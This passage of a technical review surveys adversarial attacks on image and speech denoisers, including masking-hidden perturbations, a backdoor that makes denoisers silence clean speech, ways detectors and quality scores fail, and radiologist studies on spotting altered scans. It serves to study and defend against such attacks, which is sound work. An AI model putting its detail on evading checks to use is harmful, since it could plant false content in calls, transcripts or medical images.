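Their other measurements make the claim look weaker for text than for classification. With Restormer on ImageNet-10, MIGA changes the noisy input less than I-FGSM by every measure. On Tampered-IC13 the scores conflict:

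| Restormer, noisy input before and after perturbation | I-FGSM | MIGA | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher means more alike) | 31.26 | 28.11 | I-FGSM |
| SSIM (higher means more alike) | 0.95 | 0.92 | I-FGSM |
| LPIPS (lower means more alike) | 0.07 | 0.02 | MIGA |

By PSNR, MIGA's squared change is about twice that of the cruder attack. A typical pixel changes by roughly 10 grey levels out of 255. The noise probably hides much of this, but the changes could be larger around the letters, which fill only part of each crop and so have a limited effect on the average. If LPIPS misses small local changes, as Jiang and colleagues suspected, it would understate how visible MIGA's changes are. A forced-choice test on the noisy inputs could show whether people can see them.

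Such a test would still cover only the raw input, while a person usually sees the denoised output. A low LPIPS between two noisy inputs doesn't indicate whether that output looks suspicious. Viewers might spot a halo around a changed word, or lettering that doesn't match the rest of a shop sign.

Entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are, is the only quality score in the paper that doesn't require the original picture. Restormer's outputs average 6.81 without an attack and 7.06 under MIGA, while clean photographs average 7.19, so the attacked outputs are closer to clean photographs in average entropy than the ordinary outputs are. The attack raises the average for the noisy inputs only from 7.71 to 7.72. A detector based on entropy alone doesn't look promising, although these averages don't rule out one that uses more features.

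### Filters used as defences

Li and colleagues tried several defences on the text pictures, but only as filters meant to remove the attack. Feature squeezing reduces fine detail, for instance by using fewer colour levels. Non-local means averages patches that look alike. DiffPure adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. ROUGE-L fell from 0.83 to 0.80 with feature squeezing and non-local means, and to 0.77 with DiffPure. Since the score without an attack is 0.57, DiffPure undid a little under a quarter of the attack's effect and the other two about a tenth.

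The main text gives the third filter as randomized smoothing, which adds random noise, but the results table lists DiffPure. In an appendix, Li and colleagues return to randomized smoothing and also test stronger DiffPure and an additional filter, which removes fine detail. They present these results only as example pictures, in which the false word survives.

They write that the changes "remain detectable" under these defences, meaning that the attack still worked. They did not test whether a filter could detect the attack by changing the downstream model's answer, although the inventors of feature squeezing proposed filters for that purpose. For text, the scores suggest that this check would often find nothing, because if the filter leaves the false word in place, the software reads the same word with and without the filter.

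Filters may work better against wrong labels, which Li and colleagues did not test. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) explains the principle behind a similar method, in which random noise weakens an attack's finely tuned pattern and a generative model then rebuilds the picture with the same meaning. A model-only change depends on such a pattern. But a faithful reconstruction would keep a false word in crisp letters, because the word is now part of the picture's meaning.

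### A second denoiser

An operator could also run a second denoiser on the same input and compare the results. Li and colleagues found that the attack carries over from one denoiser to another. Perturbations computed for Xformer lowered accuracy with Restormer to 35.92%, and those computed for PromptIR lowered it to 31.04%. Perturbations computed for Restormer itself lowered it only to 51.54%. This is odd, since attacks usually work best on the model they target. But those computed for Restormer produced much cleaner pictures, with a PSNR of 30.77 against about 25, so they may have traded some attack strength for image quality.

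Comparing the two denoisers doesn't detect the attack if both lead the classifier to the same wrong label. Li and colleagues don't report how often the labels agreed, and they give no such results for text. They also used the same classifier throughout, so a different classifier might be a better check than a different denoiser. Another option is BM3D, an older denoiser that uses a fixed procedure instead of a trained network and has shown some resistance to earlier attacks. Nobody seems to have tried either against MIGA.

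### A detector for a related attack

The closest thing to a measured detector concerns the tampered super-resolution models from Oak Ridge. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, examined only the output picture, without access to the classifier. They split its brightness into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and high ones to fine detail, and computed the average power in each of 256 bands:

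PSD(band k) = (1 / number of frequencies in band k) × Σ power at each frequency in band k

They then trained a standard classifier to tell from these 256 numbers whether a benign or a tampered model had produced the picture. The table gives its accuracy on equal numbers of the two kinds of picture, with the AUC in brackets. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random attacked picture a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

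| Model that produced the pictures | Detector trained on the same model | Trained only on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 84.5% (0.926) | 50.0% (0.564) | 85.6% (0.934) |
| EDSR | 97.0% (0.997) | 96.6% (0.999) | 98.5% (1.000) |
| SwinIR | 96.2% (0.997) | 86.4% (0.936) | 96.2% (0.995) |

The detector works very well on EDSR and SwinIR, but it classified every attacked SRCNN picture as clean when SRCNN was left out of its training. Reid and colleagues found that tampered versions of EDSR and SwinIR add power at the highest frequencies, while the tampered SRCNN mostly has less power there than the benign one. A detector that has learnt to flag extra fine detail therefore misses the attacked SRCNN pictures.

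Even the good results would not transfer easily to MIGA. A tampered model leaves traces in every picture it produces, so an auditor can run a hundred pictures through it and count how many the detector flags. If the detector errs on 3% of pictures from either kind of model, it would flag about 97 from a tampered model and about 3 from a benign one. MIGA alters pictures individually, so each must be judged separately, and if attacks are rare, the same error rate would make nearly all the alarms false. MIGA's pictures may also lack traces at the same frequencies, because the denoiser that produces them is unmodified.

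An adaptive attacker could also try to remove the mark. In the paper that introduced the tampered models, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues planned to make them stealthier by controlling the output's frequencies during training.

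## Speech denoisers: clean-sounding output with the wrong words

Speech denoisers remove background noise from calls and from recordings that software will transcribe, and researchers are developing them for hearing aids. An attacker can target them by altering the noisy recording, much as MIGA attacks image denoisers. The denoised speech may become unintelligible, or it may contain words the speaker never said. Listeners have no reason to question a fluent false sentence, whereas they notice gibberish at once and, on a call, can ask the speaker to repeat it.

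Dong, Yan and Wang (2022), in *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement*, describe what they believe is the first attack on a speech denoiser. They meant it to protect people from eavesdropping. If a phone app secretly records someone, the denoiser erases the words instead of cleaning up the recording. The attack could also replace the words. In one example, the speaker talked about an insurance claim, but a speech recogniser transcribed the denoised recording as "we have to look at everything before we make any final decision". The paper reports no listening test.

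### Hiding a sound under a louder one

A loud sound can make quieter sounds inaudible if they are close to it in pitch and time, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. For instance, a tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a softer one at 990 hertz. Masking continues briefly after the loud sound stops and also covers a few hundredths of a second before it starts. The MP3 format uses masking to leave out detail that nobody would hear.

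An attacker can use the same calculation. Software divides the recording into short slices of time and narrow frequency bands, and estimates how loud an added sound could be in each before people heard it. The attacker then keeps the perturbation below those thresholds. Because the speech hides the perturbation, the attack doesn't need a noisy background. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports successful attacks even on recordings with almost no noise.

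The thresholds are only estimates, and in earlier studies of speech recognisers people could still hear perturbations that stayed below them. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore lowered them all by 12 decibels, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter, and by 16 decibels for their listening tests.

### Speech that becomes unintelligible

Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four open-source denoisers: Demucs, FRCRN, MP-SENet and Full-SubNet+. They measured the damage with STOI, an intelligibility score that compares the output with the original clean speech. Without an attack, the denoisers raised a recording's STOI slightly. Under attack, Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet lowered it by about 1.0 to 1.25, on a scale that the researchers take to run from −1 to 1. Full-SubNet+ lowered it by only 0.49, but the researchers attribute this to numerical instability that disrupted their calculations,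 and they expect an attacker could get around it.

They then recruited 15 audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory for two tests that left out Full-SubNet+. The participants used their own devices and were advised to wear headphones, but no one checked whether they did. Each clip lasted five seconds and had light background noise and some echo.

| | Transcription | ABX |
|---|---|---|
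| What people heard | 6 attacked raw inputs, 6 denoised outputs without an attack, 6 attacked denoised outputs | 12 pairs of raw inputs, one attacked and one not |
| Task | Write down the words | Say which of the two a third clip matches |
| Chance level | None | 50% |
| Result | Almost no words right for attacked outputs; the other two kinds were reasonably intelligible | 59% right on average |

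With 95% confidence, the word accuracy of transcriptions was at least about 46 percentage points lower for the attacked outputs than for either of the other two kinds of clip.

The ABX result is harder to interpret. Participants scored 59%, as expected if they heard a difference in 18% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. Schwarzer and colleagues found that this was not significantly above chance (the lower 95% bound was 47.8%). If the 180 answers had been independent, guessing alone would have produced a score that high only about 1% of the time. But everyone heard the same 12 pairs, so a single pair with an audible flaw could have raised many people's scores, and the researchers chose a test that allows for this. They concede that a less conservative test might have found a significant difference. They also report substantial variation between participants and between clips, although they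 show individual scores only in a chart. Some people may well hear some of these perturbations, but a test with 12 pairs is too small to show how many do.

The ABX test covered only the raw input. People heard denoised speech only in the transcription test, which used different sentences for each kind of clip, so nobody compared a recording before and after denoising. Listeners also didn't have to judge whether a clip had been tampered with. These gaps hardly matter when the output is gibberish, because a listener who can't make out a word knows something is wrong, even if they blame the connection.

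The attack also has practical limits. The researchers computed each perturbation for one known recording, with full access to the denoiser, and a perturbation meant to work on any sentence did little harm. Someone attacking a live call would need to know the words in advance or delay the sound. To reach a hearing aid, the perturbation would also have to travel through the air. In simulations, the attack still worked this way on every denoiser except Full-SubNet+, but it needed a louder perturbation, and the researchers could hear slight crackling. The listening tests did not include these louder versions.

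### Speech that says something else

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to make a denoiser produce a different sentence. They took 100 random pairs of recordings and altered the first, noisy one so that the denoised output would match the second. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed the output, and they computed the word error rate against the attacker's sentence:

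word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the intended sentence

A low rate here means that the attack worked. The rate can exceed 100%, because a transcript may contain any number of extra words.

They tested two predictive denoisers, which compute the clean speech directly from the noisy recording. One produces the speech itself, and the other produces a mask that turns parts of the recording up or down. They also tested a diffusion denoiser, which adds random noise and removes it in steps. DistillMOS uses only the audio to estimate how listeners would rate its quality from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much quieter the perturbation was than the recording, so a negative number means the perturbation was louder.

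| Denoiser | Limits on the perturbation | Word error rate | DistillMOS of the output | Perturbation quieter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, direct | None | 2% | 4.16 | −2.9 dB |
| Predictive, direct | Masking and total energy | 20% | 2.54 | 12.9 dB |
| Predictive, mask | Masking and total energy | 23% | 2.19 | 12.9 dB |
| Diffusion | None | 47% | 3.40 | −11.0 dB |
| Diffusion | Masking and total energy | 80% | 2.12 | 7.9 dB |

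Without limits on the perturbation, the direct denoiser produced the attacker's sentence almost perfectly and with good sound quality, but the perturbation was louder than the recording meant to mask it. With limits, most of the words still came through, but the quality score fell to 2.54. So no row of the table has both a quiet perturbation and clean-sounding output.

Even in the rows with limits, Makarov and colleagues tolerated sounds up to 20 decibels above the estimated hearing threshold, so the perturbations were not hidden by the attack's own standard. When they allowed no tolerance, the word error rate with the direct denoiser rose to 137%, and the attack failed. It also failed, at 117%, when they kept the tolerance but cut the perturbation's energy until it was about 32 decibels quieter than the recording. In the successful setting, the perturbed input scored 3.19 against the original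 on POLQA, which compares the quality of two recordings on a scale from 1 to 5. This suggests an audible change, but they ran no listening test that could confirm it.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried to insert a sentence using perturbations below the thresholds, and mostly failed. Some outputs had an STOI above 0.5 against the intended sentence, but the researchers heard at most "a faint robotic hint" of it when they listened. Although a low STOI had reliably indicated unintelligible speech, a high STOI did not mean that the speech could be understood.

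This also raises doubt about the 20% word error rate, since only Whisper transcribed those outputs. For *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe ordinary denoised speech, and a large version of Whisper got more words right than the listeners did for every denoiser. People might therefore catch fewer of the attacker's words than Whisper. On the other hand, Whisper sometimes repeats the same words over and over, which can push the error rate for one recording far above 100%. With the mask denoiser, the error rates averaged 23% with a standard deviation of 90 percentage points. A single transcript like that among the 100 could produce such a spread, so the typical output may have been closer to the attacker's sentence than the average suggests.

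The two studies used different denoisers and recordings, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a perturbation that destroys speech is easier to hide than one that replaces it. A better attack could change that. Schwarzer and colleagues expect that a better measure of intelligibility might make their targeted attack work.

A listener may also hear the perturbation without suspecting an attack. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes an attack on software that converts speech into symbols for other models to process. This attack uses masking too, but the paper doesn't claim the perturbation is inaudible and compares it to café or street noise. People use denoisers because their recordings contain that kind of noise.

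### Are diffusion denoisers safer?

Makarov and colleagues found that the diffusion denoiser was harder to control, even with louder perturbations. They attribute much of this to the random noise it adds, which an attacker can't predict. When they fixed the noise in advance, the word error rate of the unlimited attack fell from 47% to 27%. Reducing the number of diffusion steps also helped the attacker.

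But they measured only how close the output came to the attacker's sentence. An 80% word error rate means that the attacker mostly failed to insert that sentence, though the diffusion denoiser may still have replaced the speaker's words with different ones.

Diffusion denoisers can produce clean-sounding speech with the wrong words even without an attack. *PASE* (2025) notes that generative denoisers, which include diffusion models, may change the words or the speaker's voice. In the listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, each listener transcribed recordings from five denoisers, along with clean and noisy recordings. SCOREQ estimates quality from 1 to 5 without the original recording.

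| Recording | Words right, people | Words right, Whisper (large) | SCOREQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 98.1% | 4.59 |
| Noisy, not denoised | 85.6% | 94.1% | 1.91 |
| After a predictive denoiser (NCSN++M) | 81.2% | 91.4% | 2.80 |
| After a diffusion denoiser (SGMSE+) | 69.0% | 77.9% | 3.46 |

The diffusion denoiser had the best quality score of the five but got the fewest words right. Makarov and colleagues attacked a smaller version of the same model, so a buyer who chose it for its resistance to attack would probably get more wrong words when no one was attacking it. People also understood the noisy recordings better than the output of any of the five denoisers.

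### Denoisers with a backdoor

An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need to alter any recording later. Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026), in *Ouroboros*, trained denoisers to work normally on noisy speech but output silence when the input is already clean. Clean speech is the trigger, so any caller in a quiet room can set it off. With a tenth of the training data altered, all four denoisers they tried silenced more than 99% of clean recordings. They also tested two of the denoisers on 60 new smartphone recordings made in a quiet room, and each silenced at least 58.

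Zhou and colleagues also trained two denoisers to output the phrase "this is a test" instead of silence. Whisper transcribed exactly that phrase from 84% of one denoiser's outputs and 46% of the other's. The researchers suspect that a poorer synthetic voice caused the lower figure, but no listeners checked this.

A standard test on noisy speech would miss the backdoor, because the denoisers' scores on PESQ, an older relative of POLQA, changed by less than 3%, and a few improved. An auditor could expose this particular backdoor by running the denoiser on clean speech. That test is easy to add but not obvious, since clean recordings don't need denoising. Further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor in most cases.

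### Quality scores as a check

An automatic quality score is the most obvious check for a call. *EventTrojan* (2023) states that developers often use one, NISQA, to assess speech in online meetings. The attack studies tested research models rather than commercial calling apps, hearing aids or transcription services, so they don't show which checks those products contain or how those products would respond to an attack.

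Nobody seems to have reported detection and false alarm rates for a quality score used to detect attacked denoiser output. Makarov and colleagues give DistillMOS scores for attacked outputs but not for ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether a score of 2.54 would stand out. Schwarzer and colleagues computed NISQA and a similar score, DNSMOS, for their attacked outputs. When they varied how strictly they hid the perturbation, they found substantial success at every setting on all measures except those two. NISQA and DNSMOS are also the only quality scores in their study that work without the original recording, as a deployed check would have to.

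Results on unattacked speech suggest why such scores may fail. In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) generated speech that sounds natural but consists of nonsense syllables. DistillMOS and another quality score, UTMOSv2, did not distinguish it from real speech. Ten people transcribed speech that software had generated from silent videos of moving lips. Their word error rates had almost no correlation with the DistillMOS scores (0.01).

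Language models did better. One check transcribed the speech and measured how well GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could predict the text. Its correlation with the listeners' error rates was 0.59 with a simple recogniser but 0.50 with a stronger one, which probably turned bad speech into more sensible text. A check of this kind might flag an attack that produces gibberish, but it would be unlikely to flag a sentence like the one about final decisions, because that sentence is good English.

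An attacker can also target the score used to measure speech quality. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) lowered the measured sound quality of recordings while keeping UTMOS, a widely used quality score, high. In one run, the recording filled with strong white noise, and small adjustments to that noise brought the score back up. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) reports that changes people hardly notice can mislead DNSMOS, another quality score, and supports this with a listening test. Both attacks altered recordings directly, but passing the recording through a denoiser before scoring it may not prevent such attacks. When Schwarzer and colleagues targeted such scores, the denoiser produced noise that fooled the scoring network.

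### Confidence as a check

Recognisers and some denoisers can also output confidence scores. Yamauchi, Murata and Seki (2026), in *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement*, compared several checks for ordinary denoising errors on about 100 hours of noisy speech. The table shows how well each check ranked the recordings by the share of words that survived denoising, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

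| Check | Rank correlation with word accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whisper's confidence in its transcript of the output | 0.77 |
| The denoiser's confidence in its own output | 0.73 |
| UTMOS of the output | 0.61 |
| DNSMOS of the raw input | 0.55 |
| DNSMOS of the output | 0.32 |

DNSMOS scores were more informative for the noisy input than for the denoised output, presumably because a generative denoiser makes nearly everything sound clean. In one example, the output sounded clean but contained corrupted words and meaningless sounds in the pauses. Its UTMOS score was 4.01 out of 5, in the top 39% of all outputs. It ranked much lower by the denoiser's own confidence, in the top 81%, but a filter strict enough to reject it would also have rejected the roughly 19% of outputs ranked below it.

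None of these errors came from an attack, and the confidence score may be less reliable at catching errors that do. A denoiser usually gets words wrong because the noise is heavy, which also lowers its confidence, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes it confident in the wrong sound. The denoiser in this study also builds speech from a fixed set of symbols, and Schwarzer and colleagues say that attacking this type would require new techniques. The published attacks therefore don't apply to it directly, and its confidence score hasn't been tested against them.

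The recogniser's confidence has a more basic weakness. If an attack makes the denoiser output a clear false sentence, the recogniser can transcribe it correctly and with high confidence, as with the false 8 in a scan. Newer checks have the same limitation because they look for transcribed words that aren't in the audio, and a successful attack on the denoiser puts the false words there. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) looks for signs that Whisper's transcript contains words that weren't spoken, including phrases it is known to insert. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) examines how much a speech model relies on the audio for each word it outputs, a method that beat checks based on the model's uncertainty.

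### Comparing recordings

A transcription service that keeps the raw recording could transcribe it before and after denoising and compare the transcripts. This looks more promising for speech than for images, because the raw input is often usable. Participants in Schwarzer and colleagues' study could understand the attacked inputs reasonably well, and Whisper did better on noisy recordings than on denoised ones even without an attack.

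The service would have to tolerate some disagreement caused by ordinary denoising errors. With the diffusion denoiser in the table above, Whisper got about one word in five wrong on unattacked speech. A sentence the attacker had entirely replaced should still stand out, but a single inserted "not" would go unnoticed. An attacker could also try to fool the recogniser on the raw recording, as other researchers have done with different perturbations. If a phone denoises the speech before sending it, the person at the other end never receives the raw recording.

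Running a second denoiser may also work better here than against MIGA. When Schwarzer and colleagues tested perturbations computed for one denoiser on the other three, those three still improved the recordings about as much as usual. Even perturbations computed for two versions of Demucs at once had only a minor effect on a third version. The researchers suggest switching between denoisers at random as a defence. A service could instead run two denoisers and flag recordings for which their outputs give different transcripts. Louder perturbations may get past these defences, since Dong and colleagues found that theirs partly carried over from one denoiser to another.

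Adding white noise to the attacked recording also weakened the attack, though only at levels that harmed normal denoising. The noisier version could still help a detector if it produced noticeably different words, even if it sounded bad. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these comparisons would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

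## Radiologists asked to find altered scans

Nobody seems to have asked people to inspect the output of an attacked image denoiser. The closest evidence comes from radiology, where researchers have altered scans, or generated them from scratch, and tested whether specialists noticed. These specialists read medical images for a living, so their results probably overstate how well inspection works in general. The studies are also only a proxy for attacks on denoisers, because a generator produced the false content and the readers rarely had an earlier version of the image to compare it with.

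### Cancers added to CT scans and removed from them

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) examined how an intruder in a hospital's network could affect a diagnosis. The software alters a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, before a radiologist opens it. It cuts a small cube from the lung image, blanks the middle, has a generative network fill the gap, and pastes the cube back. One network was trained on nodules (lumps that may be cancer) 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it adds a nodule. Another was trained on healthy samples, so it draws healthy-looking tissue over a real nodule.

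Rescaling the cube blurs it, and a smooth patch in a grainy scan could attract attention, so the software adds noise that matches the surroundings. This step would matter less in an attack on a denoiser, because people expect a denoiser's whole output to be smooth.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Thirty scans had added nodules, 30 had had all their nodules removed, and 20 were unaltered, half of them with cancer. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added nodules and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with removed ones. On the unaltered scans they made one mistake in 60 readings, so lack of skill doesn't explain the result. (These counts come from the paper's results table. Its text gives the success rate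 for removal as 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, where the table gives 90%.)

Afterwards, only one of the three radiologists reported anything abnormal, some noise near one of the removals. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that this may be inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task overlook something obvious but unrelated to it.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. Knowing about the attack helped the radiologists spot added cancers, and the share that fooled them fell from 99% to 70% (60% in the paper's introduction). Removed cancers still fooled them 90% of the time (87% in the introduction), about as often as before. A radiologist can examine a suspicious nodule, but a successful removal leaves only ordinary-looking tissue, like most of the lung. Together, the three radiologists recognised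 2 of 30 removals. They also reported removals at 5 of 23 unaltered places, a larger share than at the altered ones.

The radiologists had little confidence in these decisions, and Mirsky and colleagues expect that a radiologist who is likely to be wrong may choose not to report a suspicion.

How well a radiologist spots fakes also depends on how good the forgeries are. In a separate test, the software pasted real nodules into ten healthy scans without redrawing the surrounding tissue. One of the three radiologists viewed these along with ten genuine cancer scans. The radiologist caught all ten fakes, which had cut-off airways and mismatched noise, but also called three of the genuine scans fake.

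Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three in the study agreed closely. But they agreed about diagnoses, and later studies found that radiologists differ widely in how well they spot fakes.

A cancer-screening model also diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules, so comparing its answers with the scans would have revealed nothing.

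### Mammograms, before and after training

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked five breast-imaging specialists to find altered mammograms, then tried to train them to spot the alterations. Two generative networks altered the images, one by inserting cancerous tissue into negative images and the other by removing it from images of women with confirmed cancer. The researchers had reduced the images from up to 4,096 by 3,328 pixels to 1,728 by 1,408, partly because such networks become unstable at high resolution.

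The researchers also tested a diagnostic model they had built. It classified 363 of 438 unaltered test images correctly, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of those 363 (69.1%). Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and inserting it worked on 209 of 319. Part of this difference may reflect a bias in the model toward finding no cancer, since it had missed about two in five of the real cancers in the unaltered images.

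For the main test, each radiologist judged 436 images, half of them altered, as "real", "not real" or "unsure". In a training session, they then looked at 100 sets of three pictures without being told what to look for. Each set showed a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

| Years of experience | Altered images spotted, before training | After | Real images accepted as real, before training | After |
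|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The training clearly helped one reader, who had 12 years of experience. The reader with 13 years spotted more altered images afterwards but also rejected more real ones, so she mainly became more suspicious of all images. The least experienced reader got worse, and afterwards accepted altered images more often than real ones. The five readers averaged 64% correct answers both before and after the training.

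Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic, and consider a few extra false alarms acceptable because rechecking a real image takes little effort, while a missed attack could lead to a wrong diagnosis. That may hold for the reader who rejected 3% of real images, but it can't hold for the one who accepted only 49%, because a clinic that followed her judgement would have to recheck about half of its mammograms.

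Suspicion alone can lead radiologists to reject real images. In an earlier session, the five radiologists judged 100 images, all real, without knowing whether the set contained fakes. Three of them accepted only 53 to 60% of the images. One of these three, who had seven years of experience, accepted 94% of the real images in the next session, when half the set was altered. Zhou and colleagues think that seeing the altered images may have helped the readers recognise real ones.

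The radiologists worked at their own pace. The most accurate one was also the fastest, at about 7 seconds per image, and the least accurate was the slowest, at about 19 seconds.

None of the radiologists had to make a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. They all knew they were judging whether scans were authentic, so it also can't show how many of the radiologists would have noticed the alterations during ordinary work.

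### When nobody mentions fakes

Both studies used generative adversarial networks, which newer kinds of generator have since surpassed. Most recent reader studies use entirely synthetic images, and some don't tell the readers at first that any of the images are synthetic.

Tordjman and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, asked 17 radiologists from six countries to rate the quality of 154 X-rays and give diagnoses. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated half of the X-rays. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. A radiologist who noticed one fake and accepted the other 76 would count toward that 41%.

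Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they classified 75% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience. Diagnosing the images had done little to help the radiologists spot the fakes. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that their diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both fake and real images, so the fakes showed convincing fractures and diseases.

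The first of these results may soon be outdated. Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, notes that 76% of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, and that the study received a lot of press coverage. Radiologists who have read about it may be quicker to suspect a fake.

In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 16 radiologists to see how knowing that some images are synthetic changes the way they look at them. The radiologists first described the findings in 60 chest X-rays, unaware that half were synthetic. About ten days later, after being told that some were synthetic, they sorted the same images into real and synthetic. They spent about 30 seconds per image when diagnosing but fewer than nine when sorting, and their gaze covered 86% of the image when diagnosing but 76% when sorting.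 The areas they looked at in the two tasks overlapped by 73%. So radiologists looking for disease don't automatically check the places they would check for signs of fakery, even though they look for longer.

In the sorting task, the radiologists identified 74% of the synthetic images and 86% of the real ones. The paper's abstract gives 96.6% for the synthetic images, which seems to come from a vote among all 16 readers. Voting works well when readers make different mistakes, because the majority outvotes each error. But hospitals can't have 16 radiologists check every X-ray, and the patient's doctor usually relies on one.

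### What gives a fake away

Radiologists who know that some images are fake catch about three quarters of the fakes in some studies and far fewer in others. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a study from July 2026 in which Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams showed 20 synthetic and 10 real images to 182 radiologists. The radiologists identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. They found X-rays easier than CT scans (91% correct against 70%), and only 24% recognised the most convincing fake, a CT scan of a head. Specialists in the relevant field did slightly better than others (80.7% against 76.9%), but years of experience made no difference.

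Synthetic images made from a real scan seem to be harder to detect. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), a network turned one kind of brain MRI image into another. Two experienced neuroradiologists labeled 19.3% of the synthetic images as synthetic, but also 16.7% of the real ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. This task is closer to denoising than generating an image from a written description is, because the network takes a real patient's scan and returns a processed version.

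The clues that radiologists use to spot fake scans might also mislead them when a scan has been denoised. Tordjman told RSNA that fake X-rays "often look too perfect", with overly smooth bones and very even patterns of blood vessels. Denoisers smooth images too, so a radiologist who relied on this clue would suspect many ordinary denoised scans. Other clues, such as impossible anatomy, may be missing from an attacked scan, because most of the image would still come from the patient and the false content might be confined to one small spot.

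Asking radiologists whether a denoised scan is real or fake is awkward because a network has computed every pixel, whether or not there was an attack. A useful test would have to be about whether the scan shows the patient's anatomy correctly, and radiologists can't always judge that from the scan alone.

### A second picture for comparison

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested what happens when readers get something to compare the image with. They made chest X-rays with two general-purpose image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google. They generated half from a written description of the patient and the disease. For the other half, they also gave the generator a normal X-ray of another person of the same sex and similar age, and it added the disease to that image.

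Four radiologists judged these images one at a time, mixed with real X-rays of patients with the same diseases. They spotted 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, and they called 7.6% of the real images synthetic. Results varied between radiologists; of the 320 fakes that the OpenAI model based on real X-rays, one radiologist caught 146 and another caught 15.

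Each radiologist then saw the fakes of this second kind that they had missed. Each fake appeared beside a real X-ray showing the same disease, and the radiologist had to pick the fake. They were right 79.1% of the time for the OpenAI model and 84.4% for the Google model. Allowing for lucky guesses, they recognised about 58% and 69% of the fakes. They had already seen the fakes once and knew that each pair contained exactly one, so the comparison with a real X-ray may not be the only reason they did better.

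The real X-ray in each pair also came from a different patient, so radiologists could use it to see what real bone and lung texture look like, but not to judge whether a disease in the other image was genuine. A raw scan and its denoised version would be a more informative pair because both show the same patient. No study seems to have measured how well radiologists can spot alterations using such pairs.

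In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), 16 radiologists rated the realism of real brain scans and of versions reconstructed by generative models, which is close to asking them to find altered scans. The real scans scored only marginally higher. But the radiologists saw the images one at a time and in random order, because the researchers considered it difficult to show inputs with their reconstructions in a blinded test.

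### Too many fakes, and no clock

All of these tests contained far more fakes than a hospital would see. In the first CT trial, 75% of the scans were altered, and in the study by Wang and colleagues, 80% of the images were synthetic. Wang and colleagues warn that this high proportion may have affected how alert the readers were and how readily they called an image fake.

The proportion of synthetic images affects how often an alarm is correct. The four radiologists judged 2,403 images synthetic and were right about 2,306 of them, or 96%. If one image in 1,000 were synthetic and their detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of their alarms would be correct. They would probably raise fewer false alarms if they knew that fakes were rare, but they would then miss more fakes.

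The studies provide less evidence about time pressure, because the researchers let readers take as long as they liked and didn't compare time limits. Time per image ranged from about eight seconds in the sorting task with eye tracking to ten minutes for a CT scan. The CT readers spent ten minutes on each scan and still missed nearly all the alterations until someone warned them, so extra time alone is unlikely to help much. It is unknown whether a warned reader would still catch any alterations in a busy clinic.

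### Scans that a network reconstructs

The closest medical equivalent of a denoiser is the software that computes an MRI image from the scanner's measurements. The scanner measures the strength of different spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail. To shorten the scan, hospitals can take only some of these measurements and have a neural network fill in the rest using what it learnt in training.

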